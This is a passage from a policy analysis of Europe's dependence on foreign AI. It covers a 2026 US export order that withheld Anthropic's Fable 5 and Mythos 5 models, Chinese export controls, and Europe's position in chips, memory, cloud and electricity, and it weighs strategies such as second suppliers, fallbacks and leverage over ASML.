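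An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of Congress from both parties also questioned the order in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the consultation process the 2018 act requires, and whether other available models had the same abilities as Fable 5.

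Lifting the controls left these questions open. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", which does not settle whether the department could require one in the first place. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. A contract cannot protect a European customer from this, because an American provider has to obey the order whatever it has promised.

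### What European users lost

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites the member of parliament Al Carns, who said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The practical damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so hardly any hospital can have built anything important on it, and users still had Opus 4.8. If the Ghent hospital had moved its discharge letters to Fable 5 that week, its staff would have moved them back and lost a few hours.

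A similar order would do much more harm if customers had already used the model for a year, because the hospital would then face the switching costs described earlier. An order could also cover the provider's older models, leaving customers with nothing from that provider to fall back on.

Cyber defenders had more to lose because Opus 4.8 was no substitute for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss. It is less clear which European bodies had access before the cutoff. The Next Web counted ENISA and NATO among those cut off, but ENISA had only been offered access. CPO Magazine listed NATO among some 150 organisations about to join Glasswing in early June, so NATO may have had the model for a few days or not at all.

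Fable 5 was also slightly worse when it returned. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Those requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. This affects customers everywhere, including Europeans, who had no part in the dispute.

### Late and weaker versions

ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's offer, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then a newer version, 5.1, was out, but ENISA did not get it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, reportedly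 did not get 5.1 either.

The export controls account for only 18 days of those five months. Anthropic itself chose mostly American partners in April, and talks with ENISA over terms took up much of the remaining time. The US government may have lengthened the end of that period, since on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with it over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. But even a firm American promise never to use export controls would not have given ENISA the model in April.

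Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Apple limited the harm from the delay, because they fix flaws in software that Europeans also use, and a European hospital gets the repair with its next update. But American partners had no reason to look for flaws in a Belgian patient database or an Estonian tax system, so European defenders had to do that themselves with weaker tools.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also arrived late, this time without a government order. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release them only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish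 it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A European company planning next year's purchases therefore cannot look up which models might reach it late.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. But those powers are for checking whether a model complies with the AI Act, and they do not entitle ENISA to use an American model for its daily work.

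Relying on Chinese suppliers carries a similar risk. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as well as technology that is already public. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

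The American and Chinese measures restrict different things. Lutnick's letter stopped Europeans from using a model remotely. Under the Chinese draft, a European company could still rent a restricted model over the internet, but its supplier might need Beijing's permission to install it on the company's own servers. Neither measure can affect open weights already downloaded in Europe.

### Data and prices

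A foreign government can also leave the service running and read what passes through it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with the right warrant or court order demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is on a server in Belgium. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he added that this had never happened. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, the EU's Court of Justice twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and it is now reviewing their replacement (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*).

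Safety measures can make the data risk worse. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that this policy hurts it with customers. If the Ghent hospital used Fable 5, an American company would hold its patients' details for a month, and an American court could order the company to hand them over. A shorter retention period would leave less data for anyone to demand or steal.

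Prices worry European officials less, and so far with good reason. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Suppose a hospital uses a model to write discharge letters, each requiring 20,000 tokens of records and 1,000 tokens of output. At Fable 5's price, each letter would cost 20 cents for input and 5 cents for output, or $25,000 a year for 100,000 letters. At the Preview's price, the same letters would cost $62,500. The increase would be unwelcome, but the hospital would still pay less than one doctor's salary. It would be a much bigger problem for a software company that runs AI agents all day, though the company could move some of the work to a cheaper model.

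In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the Europe 2031 scenario's argument that Europe should offer hyperscalers incentives, such as help with energy and permitting, to secure access to frontier models. She thinks that people who fear losing access will give up almost anything to keep it. The June case adds a practical objection. A hyperscaler or model developer that accepts these incentives still cannot promise that the Commerce Department will not interfere with its customers.

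### Pressure in unrelated disputes

A government might also restrict a service to punish someone for reasons unrelated to technology. The usual European example is the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, which barred American companies from providing him with services. That May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

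Microsoft disputes part of this story, saying that it never ceased or suspended its services to the court and was in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Khan lost his Microsoft account, but it is unclear who decided this, and the court as a whole kept its email. The case shows that a quarrel over a war in the Middle East can lead to a European-based official losing his email, and the same sanctions would have covered an American AI model. It is poor evidence that Washington can cut off an institution's services at will, because Washington never tried to. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package.

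Nothing comparable is known from June 2026. The letters that journalists and lawyers have described contained no demands on any European government. But the EU has clearly considered the possibility. Its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington that month to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that his main request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and that he did not get it. When the two sides prepared a technology dialogue soon afterwards, Regnier told Axios that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

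### Armed forces and cyber defenders

Dependence is most serious for armed forces and security agencies, which must operate during crises, when a foreign government might change its mind about access. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said after the shutdown that the most capable models were already in use in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity. According to Chatham House, the US National Security Agency uses Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, reportedly with help from Anthropic's engineers. European allies had to ask for the model. Stanciuc reported growing frustration about this before NATO met in Ankara in July, although the official programme hardly mentioned it (*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, 2026).

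European cyber defence now relies largely on American models. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA has Mythos 5, for defensive use only, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. Having two suppliers helped in June, when the EU could still use OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber, but both suppliers are American. NATO's operational command also depends on an American company, Palantir, for Maven, a system that combines battlefield data and can use large language models. The Commission is building a secure platform, due at the end of 2026, for testing advanced models, but the models on it will still come from abroad unless Europe has its own.

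A defence ministry that relies on a foreign model must also accept the supplier's rules. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose", because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Pentagon could not get the terms it wanted, so a much smaller military such as Belgium's has little chance of setting its own.

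France took a different route in January 2026, when its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives the services and several public research bodies access to the company's models and software. The ministry's AI agency oversees the work, and the models run on French infrastructure. The US government could not end this access by instructing an American model provider to withdraw it, though the chips the models run on are a separate problem.

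This independence means using a weaker model. A model some way behind the frontier is probably good enough for translating intercepted messages or summarising maintenance reports, but when the task is finding flaws in military software before an opponent does, the gap could decide who wins. Mistral's high score on the vulnerability test described earlier is encouraging, but it is a single test. BNP Paribas and Mistral have also begun work on a European alternative to Mythos.

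### Are the fears overblown?

Reiners thinks they are. On this view, officials reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak and used export controls because they had no other legal tool. A government that wanted to coerce Europe could choose measures that do less damage to its own most valuable companies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration's real target was Anthropic, which it had been feuding with for months. American customers also lost both models, and access to Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks.

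The United States also wants to sell its AI abroad. Its AI export programme offers American consortia financing, easier export licences and help in winning foreign contracts, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). Kerry was acting commerce secretary when the Snowden story broke, and saw Europeans look for other suppliers because they distrusted Washington. He argues that the June order undermined the government's own export strategy. These are good reasons to doubt that any administration would cut off the whole of Europe for long.

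The safety explanation is only partly convincing. Anthropic had itself described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, so officials had to take seriously a report that someone had got round Fable 5's safeguards. But nationality is a poor test of danger, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a Dutch criminal can. Reiners's point about legal tools partly explains the use of nationality, because export law applies to foreigners, but it does not explain why American organisations got Mythos 5 back first while allied cyber agencies waited. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is a broader aim than fixing a jailbreak.

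The commercial argument is also weakest where Europe is most exposed. Lost revenue deters a long, general cut-off, but does little to prevent a short one, a delay for a handful of security agencies, or a mistake. Anthropic says the June cut-off, when British hospitals lost a model on a Friday night, was a mistake. Such a loss does not require hostility to Europe, and it does the same harm to a customer without a fallback. A tested backup model would cover the Ghent hospital's needs for 18 days, but an air force that has built its targeting software around one American model has no similarly cheap remedy.

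Reiners proposes that Washington guarantee its allies access to American AI. That would help with planning, but unless Congress wrote the guarantee into law, the Commerce Department could end it by letter, which is how the department imposed and then removed the June controls.

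## Which parts of the AI supply chain does Europe lack, and which does it control?

Europe makes the machines that print the world's most advanced chips, and it is a strong supplier of some chemicals and specialised tools. It designs and manufactures almost no AI chips and supplies almost none of their memory, and American companies run most of its cloud. Even the French armed forces, which run Mistral's models on French infrastructure, need foreign processors.

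### Minerals and chemicals

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Chip factories also need dozens of other elements, and China dominates the supply of several. It accounts for about 79% of germanium production, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on semiconductors. The report's annexes put its share of raw gallium at 98%. In August 2023 China began to require export licences for both metals, and prices rose by about 20%.

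AI processors are made mostly of silicon, so a gallium shortage would first affect the chips that manage electric power and radio signals. European companies are good at making these chips, which data centres need alongside AI processors.

For the more specialised materials, Japan matters more than China. Japanese companies supply about 90% of photoresist, the light-sensitive film that factories spread on wafers. Ajinomoto, also Japanese, has about 95% of the market for an insulating film that large processors need in their packages. Europe is strong in precursors, the molecules that factories use to deposit layers a few atoms thick. Merck of Germany and Air Liquide of France together have more than half of the world market for advanced precursors. Switching to another supplier can take months, because a factory has to test each new gas or chemical on its own machines first.

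### ASML's machines

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers coated with a light-sensitive film called photoresist. The factory then washes away part of the film, and the rest acts as a stencil through which other machines remove or add material. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers made this way, each aligned with the one below to within a few millionths of a millimetre.

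Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 248 or 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A factory can use DUV to make chips up to roughly the "7-nanometre" generation by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slow and produces more faulty chips. The best AI chips belong to later generations, which TSMC and Samsung make with EUV.

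Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. ASML spent roughly two decades developing the technology before customers used it in mass production, and a rival would need many of the same specialised suppliers.

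ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, so every frontier developer depends on it. The Commission's annexes put its share of all lithography sales at 92% in 2023. ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* gives 79%, and The Innovator's *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, an account of a study by the think tank The Future Society, gives 78%. The lower figures leave a larger share to the Japanese companies Canon and Nikon, but only in the DUV market.

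Europe has a few other strong toolmakers. According to The Innovator, the Dutch company ASM International has about 55% of the market for machines that deposit material one atomic layer at a time, and Austria's EV Group has 56% of the market for machines that bond wafers. BESI, also Dutch, sells 43% of the machines that attach chips to their packages. But American and Japanese companies lead in most other steps. Japan's Tokyo Electron has 92% of the market for machines that apply and develop photoresist, so a factory with an EUV machine almost always needs one of Tokyo Electron's machines too.

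### Could Europe use ASML as leverage?

ECFR, a think tank, argues that the EU should trade access to lithography machines for computing power and frontier models, and use that access to deter suppliers from sending Europe downgraded versions. China's experience suggests that the machines are important enough to give the EU this bargaining power. Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have struggled to increase production of chips at 7 nanometres and below because they lack advanced lithography. But the Netherlands restricted those exports at Washington's urging, so the main evidence for ASML's power comes from a case in which it served American policy.

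The United States can itself restrict ASML's sales, because ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego and American export law can cover foreign machines that contain American parts or technology. The Commission accepts that Europe's strength in lithography "depends on coordination with the United States".

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use this power more aggressively. It would give allies 150 days to match American controls on China before the United States imposed its own, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). ASML could then no longer sell China its immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer. It also could not service the roughly 343 already there, even through remote software updates or technical advice.

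The Dutch government called the US bill to curb ASML's exports unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, he will ask Washington not to enforce it and may consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech* (Ma, 2026). Europe would need control over ASML's exports before it could use them to bargain, and it is currently trying to keep that control.

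A ban on new machines would also work slowly, because installed machines would keep producing chips. Withholding maintenance would have an effect sooner. But according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warns that other technicians could take over the work in China and that the West would then permanently lose its influence. Fouquet has a commercial interest in giving this warning. It is plausible for DUV machines, which Chinese engineers have used for years, but less plausible for EUV machines, which ASML has never been allowed to ship to China.

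If the US government withheld a frontier model and Europe wanted to retaliate by withholding EUV machines, it would also have trouble finding the right target. The main buyers of these machines are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Intel and Micron in the United States. Stopping deliveries to TSMC would eventually hurt Nvidia, but would also delay the chips that European data centres have ordered.

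ASML itself would suffer quickly. Bank of America estimates that a full ban on immersion DUV sales and service in China would cut its revenue by 14–15%, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Losing its customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would be far worse, and Europe has hardly any advanced factories that could buy the machines instead. ECFR expects some reluctance to use this lever because the Netherlands would bear the cost. Washington would not believe that Europe would do this much damage to its most valuable technology company to get ENISA a model three months sooner, so the threat is credible only against something drastic, such as a general cut-off of AI chips.

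### Chip design

American companies sold 96% of the AI chips bought in the EU in 2024. Nvidia, the largest of them, designs chips and pays other companies to make them. European companies have less than 1% of this "fabless" market, and none is among the top 40 fabless firms by revenue. The EU has about 4% of the world's chip designers, although design accounts for more than half of the chip industry's value added.

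Engineers need special software to lay out and check a chip with billions of transistors. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Germany's Siemens EDA have about 80% of this market. Siemens built this business by buying the American company Mentor Graphics, and the Commission warns that US export controls could therefore cover its products too. In May 2025 the United States briefly required licences to supply such software to Chinese customers. The Commission judges that a similar restriction on Europe would severely limit Europe's ability to design advanced chips.

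### Manufacturing, packaging and memory

In 2023 Taiwan had 77% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below, and South Korea had the other 23%. Intel's factory in Leixlip, Ireland, can make chips about one generation behind the best, but Intel uses that capacity for its own products. The EU has about 8% of the world's total chipmaking capacity, mostly for older chips used in cars and industrial machines. A new factory in Dresden, led by TSMC, will begin with 28- and 22-nanometre chips and later make 16- and 12-nanometre ones, which are still several generations too old for frontier AI.

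An advanced chip factory costs $20–30 billion, and building one in South Korea costs about half as much as in the EU. A factory also needs steady orders from chip designers, but Europe has few designers, partly because it has no advanced factory for them to work with. If a government subsidised only the factory, the machines could stand idle.

The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, estimates that Europe would need a dozen advanced chip factories for full autonomy, costing about €408 billion, plus €200 billion for the surrounding supply chain. It got the €408 billion by simply multiplying the cost of TSMC's Arizona site by twelve. Europe would need far fewer factories to make only its own AI chips.

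A packaging plant cuts the finished wafer into chips and puts each one in a case that supplies power, removes heat and connects the chip to other parts. For AI chips, the plant also mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base. China and Taiwan have 58% of the world's contract packaging and testing plants, and none of the 20 largest companies in the business has its headquarters in the EU.

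High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a particular bottleneck. It consists of stacked memory chips with thousands of connections to the processor. Without it, a fast AI processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market, with SK Hynix in the lead in 2025. Europe has no significant memory production of any kind. The European Commission cites estimates from February 2026 that supply covers only 56–66% of HBM demand, and it expects memory shortages to last until at least 2027. A European start-up with an excellent AI chip would have to compete with Nvidia for the same memory.

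### Data centres and cloud services

The EU has about 20% of the world's data centre capacity, compared with 42% in the United States. Its share of AI compute is only 5%, because most of its data centres contain ordinary servers. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on cloud and AI puts the EU's data centre capacity in 2025 at 12.4 gigawatts, almost 3 gigawatts short of demand. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland have 65% of that capacity.

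American companies control most of the cloud market in Europe. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of it, while the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. The top five providers in the Commission's June report are all American (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). European providers' combined share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The Commission wants it to reach 30% by 2035 (Agence Europe, *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*). To do that, European providers would have to grow considerably faster than the market, which is already growing very fast.

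European cloud providers have much less money to invest than their American competitors. The French provider OVHcloud made €361 million of capital investments in its 2025 financial year, while Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in a single quarter. Amazon offers more than 200 cloud services and OVHcloud about 80. But European providers do well at most of the services that European businesses use most: email, office software, file storage, databases and processing power. The Ghent hospital could move its files and databases to a European cloud if it were willing to pay for the switch. It would have more trouble replacing ready-made AI tools, and the new provider's servers would still contain American-designed chips.

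Staying with a foreign supplier can also be expensive. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one server do the work of several, users, who had few European alternatives, reported price increases of 800–1,500%.

### Electricity and the grid

Electricity makes up 40–50% of a data centre's operating costs. The table shows the yearly electricity bill for a data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock, based on industrial prices from the Commission's June report. The prices are for 2025, except China's, which is for 2024.

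| Location | Price per kWh | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| China | €0.081 | €71 million |
| United States | €0.090 | €79 million |
| Finland | €0.101 | €88 million |
| Sweden | €0.121 | €106 million |
| EU average | €0.190 | €166 million |
| Germany | €0.275 | €241 million |
| Ireland | €0.296 | €259 million |

The European prices are for medium-sized industrial users and include non-recoverable taxes. A large data centre may well pay less, so the real gap with the United States is probably smaller. The AI chips in a data centre of this size would also cost billions of euros, so the difference in electricity bills is important but not decisive. A developer who wants cheap power can build in Finland and pay only slightly more than in the United States.

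The wait for a grid connection is a bigger problem. A connection takes about 3–5 years in Italy or Spain and 7–10 years in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin, and some projects face delays of up to 13 years. AI chips stay competitive for perhaps four years, so chips ordered at the same time as a Frankfurt connection could be obsolete before the power arrives. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2025, the grid operator has in effect stopped accepting new ones in Dublin. This has reportedly stalled investments of €8–10 billion.

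Former industrial sites with an existing grid connection are much quicker to use, though many are too small. Some operators are considering installing their own gas turbines, which would add to emissions. European governments can build power lines and speed up permits without foreign permission, but access to Nvidia's chips and South Korean memory depends on it.

### How long would replacements take?

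Official sources give few estimates of how long it would take to replace a part of the supply chain. The estimates below are rough and assume strong political support and plenty of money. For manufacturing, the best guide is TSMC's first factory in Arizona, which TSMC announced in 2020 and where it began volume production at the end of 2024. Europe would probably need longer, since permits alone take 10–18 months in the EU, compared with about six in Taiwan.

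| Layer | Main suppliers today | Rough time for Europe to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | China | 3–5 years, as a by-product of aluminium refining |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD | 3–5 years for a usable chip, longer for a competitive one |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | 10 years or more |
| Advanced manufacturing | TSMC, Samsung | 5–7 years with one of them as a partner, well over 10 without |
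| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 5–7 years with one of them as a partner, well over 10 without |
| Basic cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 1–3 years for a single organisation |

A partner would shorten the wait by bringing the thousands of manufacturing settings and tricks its engineers have learned over the years. But a TSMC factory in Germany would still belong to TSMC. It would protect Europe better against a blockade of Taiwan than against an order from the US government, because TSMC's factories also depend on American machines and software.

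### Three disputes in 2025

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers by how freely they could buy American AI chips. Ten EU states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, would face almost no limits. The other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, would each face a national cap of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. One AI gigafactory in Poland would have needed at least twice the cap.

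The Commission objected that the rule would divide the EU's single market. ECFR, which counts 18 restricted member states instead of 17, calls the EU's reaction muted. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply, so no Polish data centre lost chips because of it. But the rule exposed a weakness in the idea that Europe could use ASML as leverage, because the Dutch government, which controls ASML's export licences, was in the favoured group and had the least reason to use them that way.

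The dispute over Nexperia that autumn concerned much simpler chips. Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, and its cheap components go into most cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister issued an order letting him block or reverse decisions that could harm the company's future in Europe. China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's sites in China. Nexperia makes wafers in Europe but sends many of them to China for packaging, so it could not get those chips back.

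Carmakers warned of production stoppages, and the Commission cites an estimate of €5 billion in lost output. China eased the ban in early November, but shortages continued, and in December Honda announced it would halt some plants in Japan and China. The Netherlands had legal authority over the company and Europe had the factories that made the wafers, but neither helped while China controlled the cheap last step of production. Servers also contain many such simple components, so a data centre can be short of parts even if Nvidia delivers on time.

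China's restrictions on rare earths affected Europe even though its trade dispute was with the United States. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in motors and precision machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. The requirement applied to buyers everywhere, and by June some European car-parts factories had stopped production.

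In October China announced much broader rules, under which foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Officials would review uses in advanced chipmaking case by case. ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets, so Beijing could have claimed authority over exports of machines that chipmakers cannot buy elsewhere. European manufacturers got relief through a deal between the United States and China. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences.

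## What does strategic autonomy require of an AI supply chain?

Strategic autonomy requires that no foreign government can stop essential work in Europe by withholding a part of the AI supply chain. It does not require Europe to make every part itself, which Europe could not do within ten years. European governments can guard against a cutoff by making a part at home, buying it from several suppliers, keeping reserves and fallbacks, or controlling something that the supplier's country needs.

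### Making the part at home

A European owner with a European factory answers to European law, so a foreign government cannot simply order it to stop deliveries. This protection is the most expensive, and it is slow to build. It takes a year or more for basic cloud services and well over ten years for advanced chips without a foreign partner. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the Commission's investment targets: an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories. The Commission expects private investors to provide much of this money.

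A European factory may still need foreign machines, chemicals or design software, which moves the dependence further up the supply chain. Its products may also be poor. In the 1970s and 1980s, Brazil strictly controlled imports of small computers to help its own manufacturers. The local machines were expensive and often copies of American ones, and a black market developed. Fortune (2026) recounts this through Ana Paula Assis, then a young entrepreneur and now a senior executive at IBM. IBM has an obvious interest in arguing against such controls, but the policy did leave Brazilian businesses with worse computers.

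The economist Olivier Darmouni considers making cutting-edge AI chips in Europe unrealistic in the short term and suggests making memory chips instead, according to HEC Paris' *EU aims to ensure foreign governments or firms cannot disrupt tech services*. Europe has no significant memory production either, so this would not be quick. But memory is scarce, so a new European producer would find customers.

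### Buying from several suppliers

Adding a second supplier costs much less than building a factory. The customer pays to connect and test another service, and loses some of its bulk discount. The switch can take weeks for an AI model behind a standard interface, and a year or more for a whole cloud system.

The protection a second supplier provides depends on whether the same event can stop both. Suppose, for illustration, that an American provider has a 5% chance of failing the Ghent hospital in any year, with 3% from an order from Washington and 2% from bankruptcy or technical trouble. With a second American provider, the chance of losing both is still just over 3%, because one order can cover both. With a French provider that is equally unreliable but for unrelated reasons, the chance falls to 0.25%.

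This strategy is useless where there is only one supplier, as with the most advanced lithography machines. It can also fail in a general shortage, when the second supplier has nothing to spare for a new customer.

### Keeping reserves and fallbacks

A reserve gives a government time to respond to a supply disruption. Gallium keeps for years and is cheap to store, but AI chips age quickly. At €50,000 per chip, the price implied by the earlier example of a €5 billion cluster, 10,000 spare chips would cost €500 million and lose about €125 million in value each year. It makes more sense to use the chips than to store them, with contracts that give hospitals and armed forces priority in an emergency.

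The natural fallback for a rented model is an open-weight model on the customer's own server. A model as large as Mistral Large 4 needs roughly eight chips, so at the same price per chip the server would cost €400,000, or €100,000 a year over four years. That yearly cost is about four times what the Ghent hospital would pay for its discharge letters at Fable 5's price. Ten hospitals sharing the server would pay €10,000 a year each, and a smaller model would cost less. The hospital could have its fallback working within months.

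Singh and Sengupta recommend that India take similar precautions by running sensitive public services on domestic machines, writing exit clauses into contracts, and keeping domestic fallbacks for critical work. They also want public-facing models checked continuously after deployment. Backups need the same checks, because one left untested since the last software update may not work when supply is cut off. Reserves also need to last until replacements arrive.

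### Controlling something others need

In September 2026 the French and Dutch governments declared that Europe "must remain indispensable in the AI and compute tech stack" (Government of the Netherlands, *Franco-Dutch Tech Dialogue*, 2026). They pointed to lithography machines and embedded AI, which runs inside products such as cars. A supplier's country has a reason not to cut Europe off if Europe can retaliate.

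Holding such a threat in reserve costs little beyond the research needed to keep the lead. Building the position behind it from nothing can take decades, as it did for ASML. Carrying out the threat reduces sales and gives every customer a reason to look for a substitute. The threat also doesn't protect against bankruptcies, outages or mistakes, and the US government also has power over ASML's exports.

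The position doesn't have to involve advanced technology. China stopped car production in 2025 by holding back Nexperia's simple chips at the packaging stage. Europe might therefore gain as much from keeping its lead in chemical precursors as from trying to build a lead in AI processors.

For most public services, a tested fallback probably gives the most protection per euro. It does not help a country train a new frontier model after its chip supply stops. For that, Europe would need its own chip production or a credible threat of retaliation.

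### A planner's model of sovereignty

Singh and Sengupta's model, introduced earlier for its rule on openness, also covers how to divide a budget. A planner spends money on four pillars: data (D), compute (C), control over models (M) and norms (N), which means embedding local languages, values and priorities. Spending x on data, compute or norms produces a capacity of

1 − e^(−ax)

This starts at 0 and rises towards 1, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The number a measures how much a country gets for its money. Models get an additional term, because data and compute together make it easier to build them:

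M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC

The planner caps M at 1, and θ measures how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. The sovereignty score S is a weighted average of the four capacities. The planner then maximises

αS + (1 − α)g·ln(1 + kO) − λpO

where α is the weight on sovereignty, O is openness, and the last two terms are the benefits and risks of foreign links. The best plan spends on each pillar until another euro would add the same amount of sovereignty in all of them. A pillar in which even the first euro adds too little gets nothing.

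The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real country. The planner has €10 billion and weights the four pillars equally, with a = 0.2 per billion euros and θ = 0.5.

| Data / compute / models / norms (€ billion) | Sovereignty score S |
|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 10 / 0 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 / 2.5 / 2.5 / 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 3 / 3 / 2 / 2 | 0.42 |

The plan in the last row is very close to the best possible one. It puts more into data and compute because they also help with models, but it scores barely higher than an equal split. Putting everything into models gives only about half the score.

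Small changes in a government's attitude to sovereignty or risk can produce large changes in policy. With α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4, λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.75. It falls to 0.35 if the government raises the weight on sovereignty to 0.7, and to 0.25 if the government keeps the original weight but doubles its concern about risk (λ = 2).

The formula also builds in a preference for spreading money, because it treats the first euro in each pillar as the most productive. But a training cluster below a certain size cannot produce a frontier model. When projects have a high minimum size, a small budget spread over four pillars could achieve nothing in any of them.

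The model also treats spending at home and openness abroad as separate decisions. Singh and Sengupta write that contracts and safeguards reduce exposure, but in their equations nothing the planner buys can lower p. If a tested fallback reduced p from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the best level of openness would rise from 0.75 to 1, because the hospital could rent the best American model with less risk. The equations also leave out the years it takes to build anything and the chance that another government will respond to threats.

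### The Technological Sovereignty Package

In a joint paper, France and Germany distinguish defensive sovereignty, which protects against coercion, from proactive sovereignty, which builds up European research and industry. The Commission tries to advance both in the package it presented on 3 June 2026, which contains two proposed laws (the Cloud and AI Development Act and a revised Chips Act), an Open Source Strategy, and a plan for digital technology in the energy sector.

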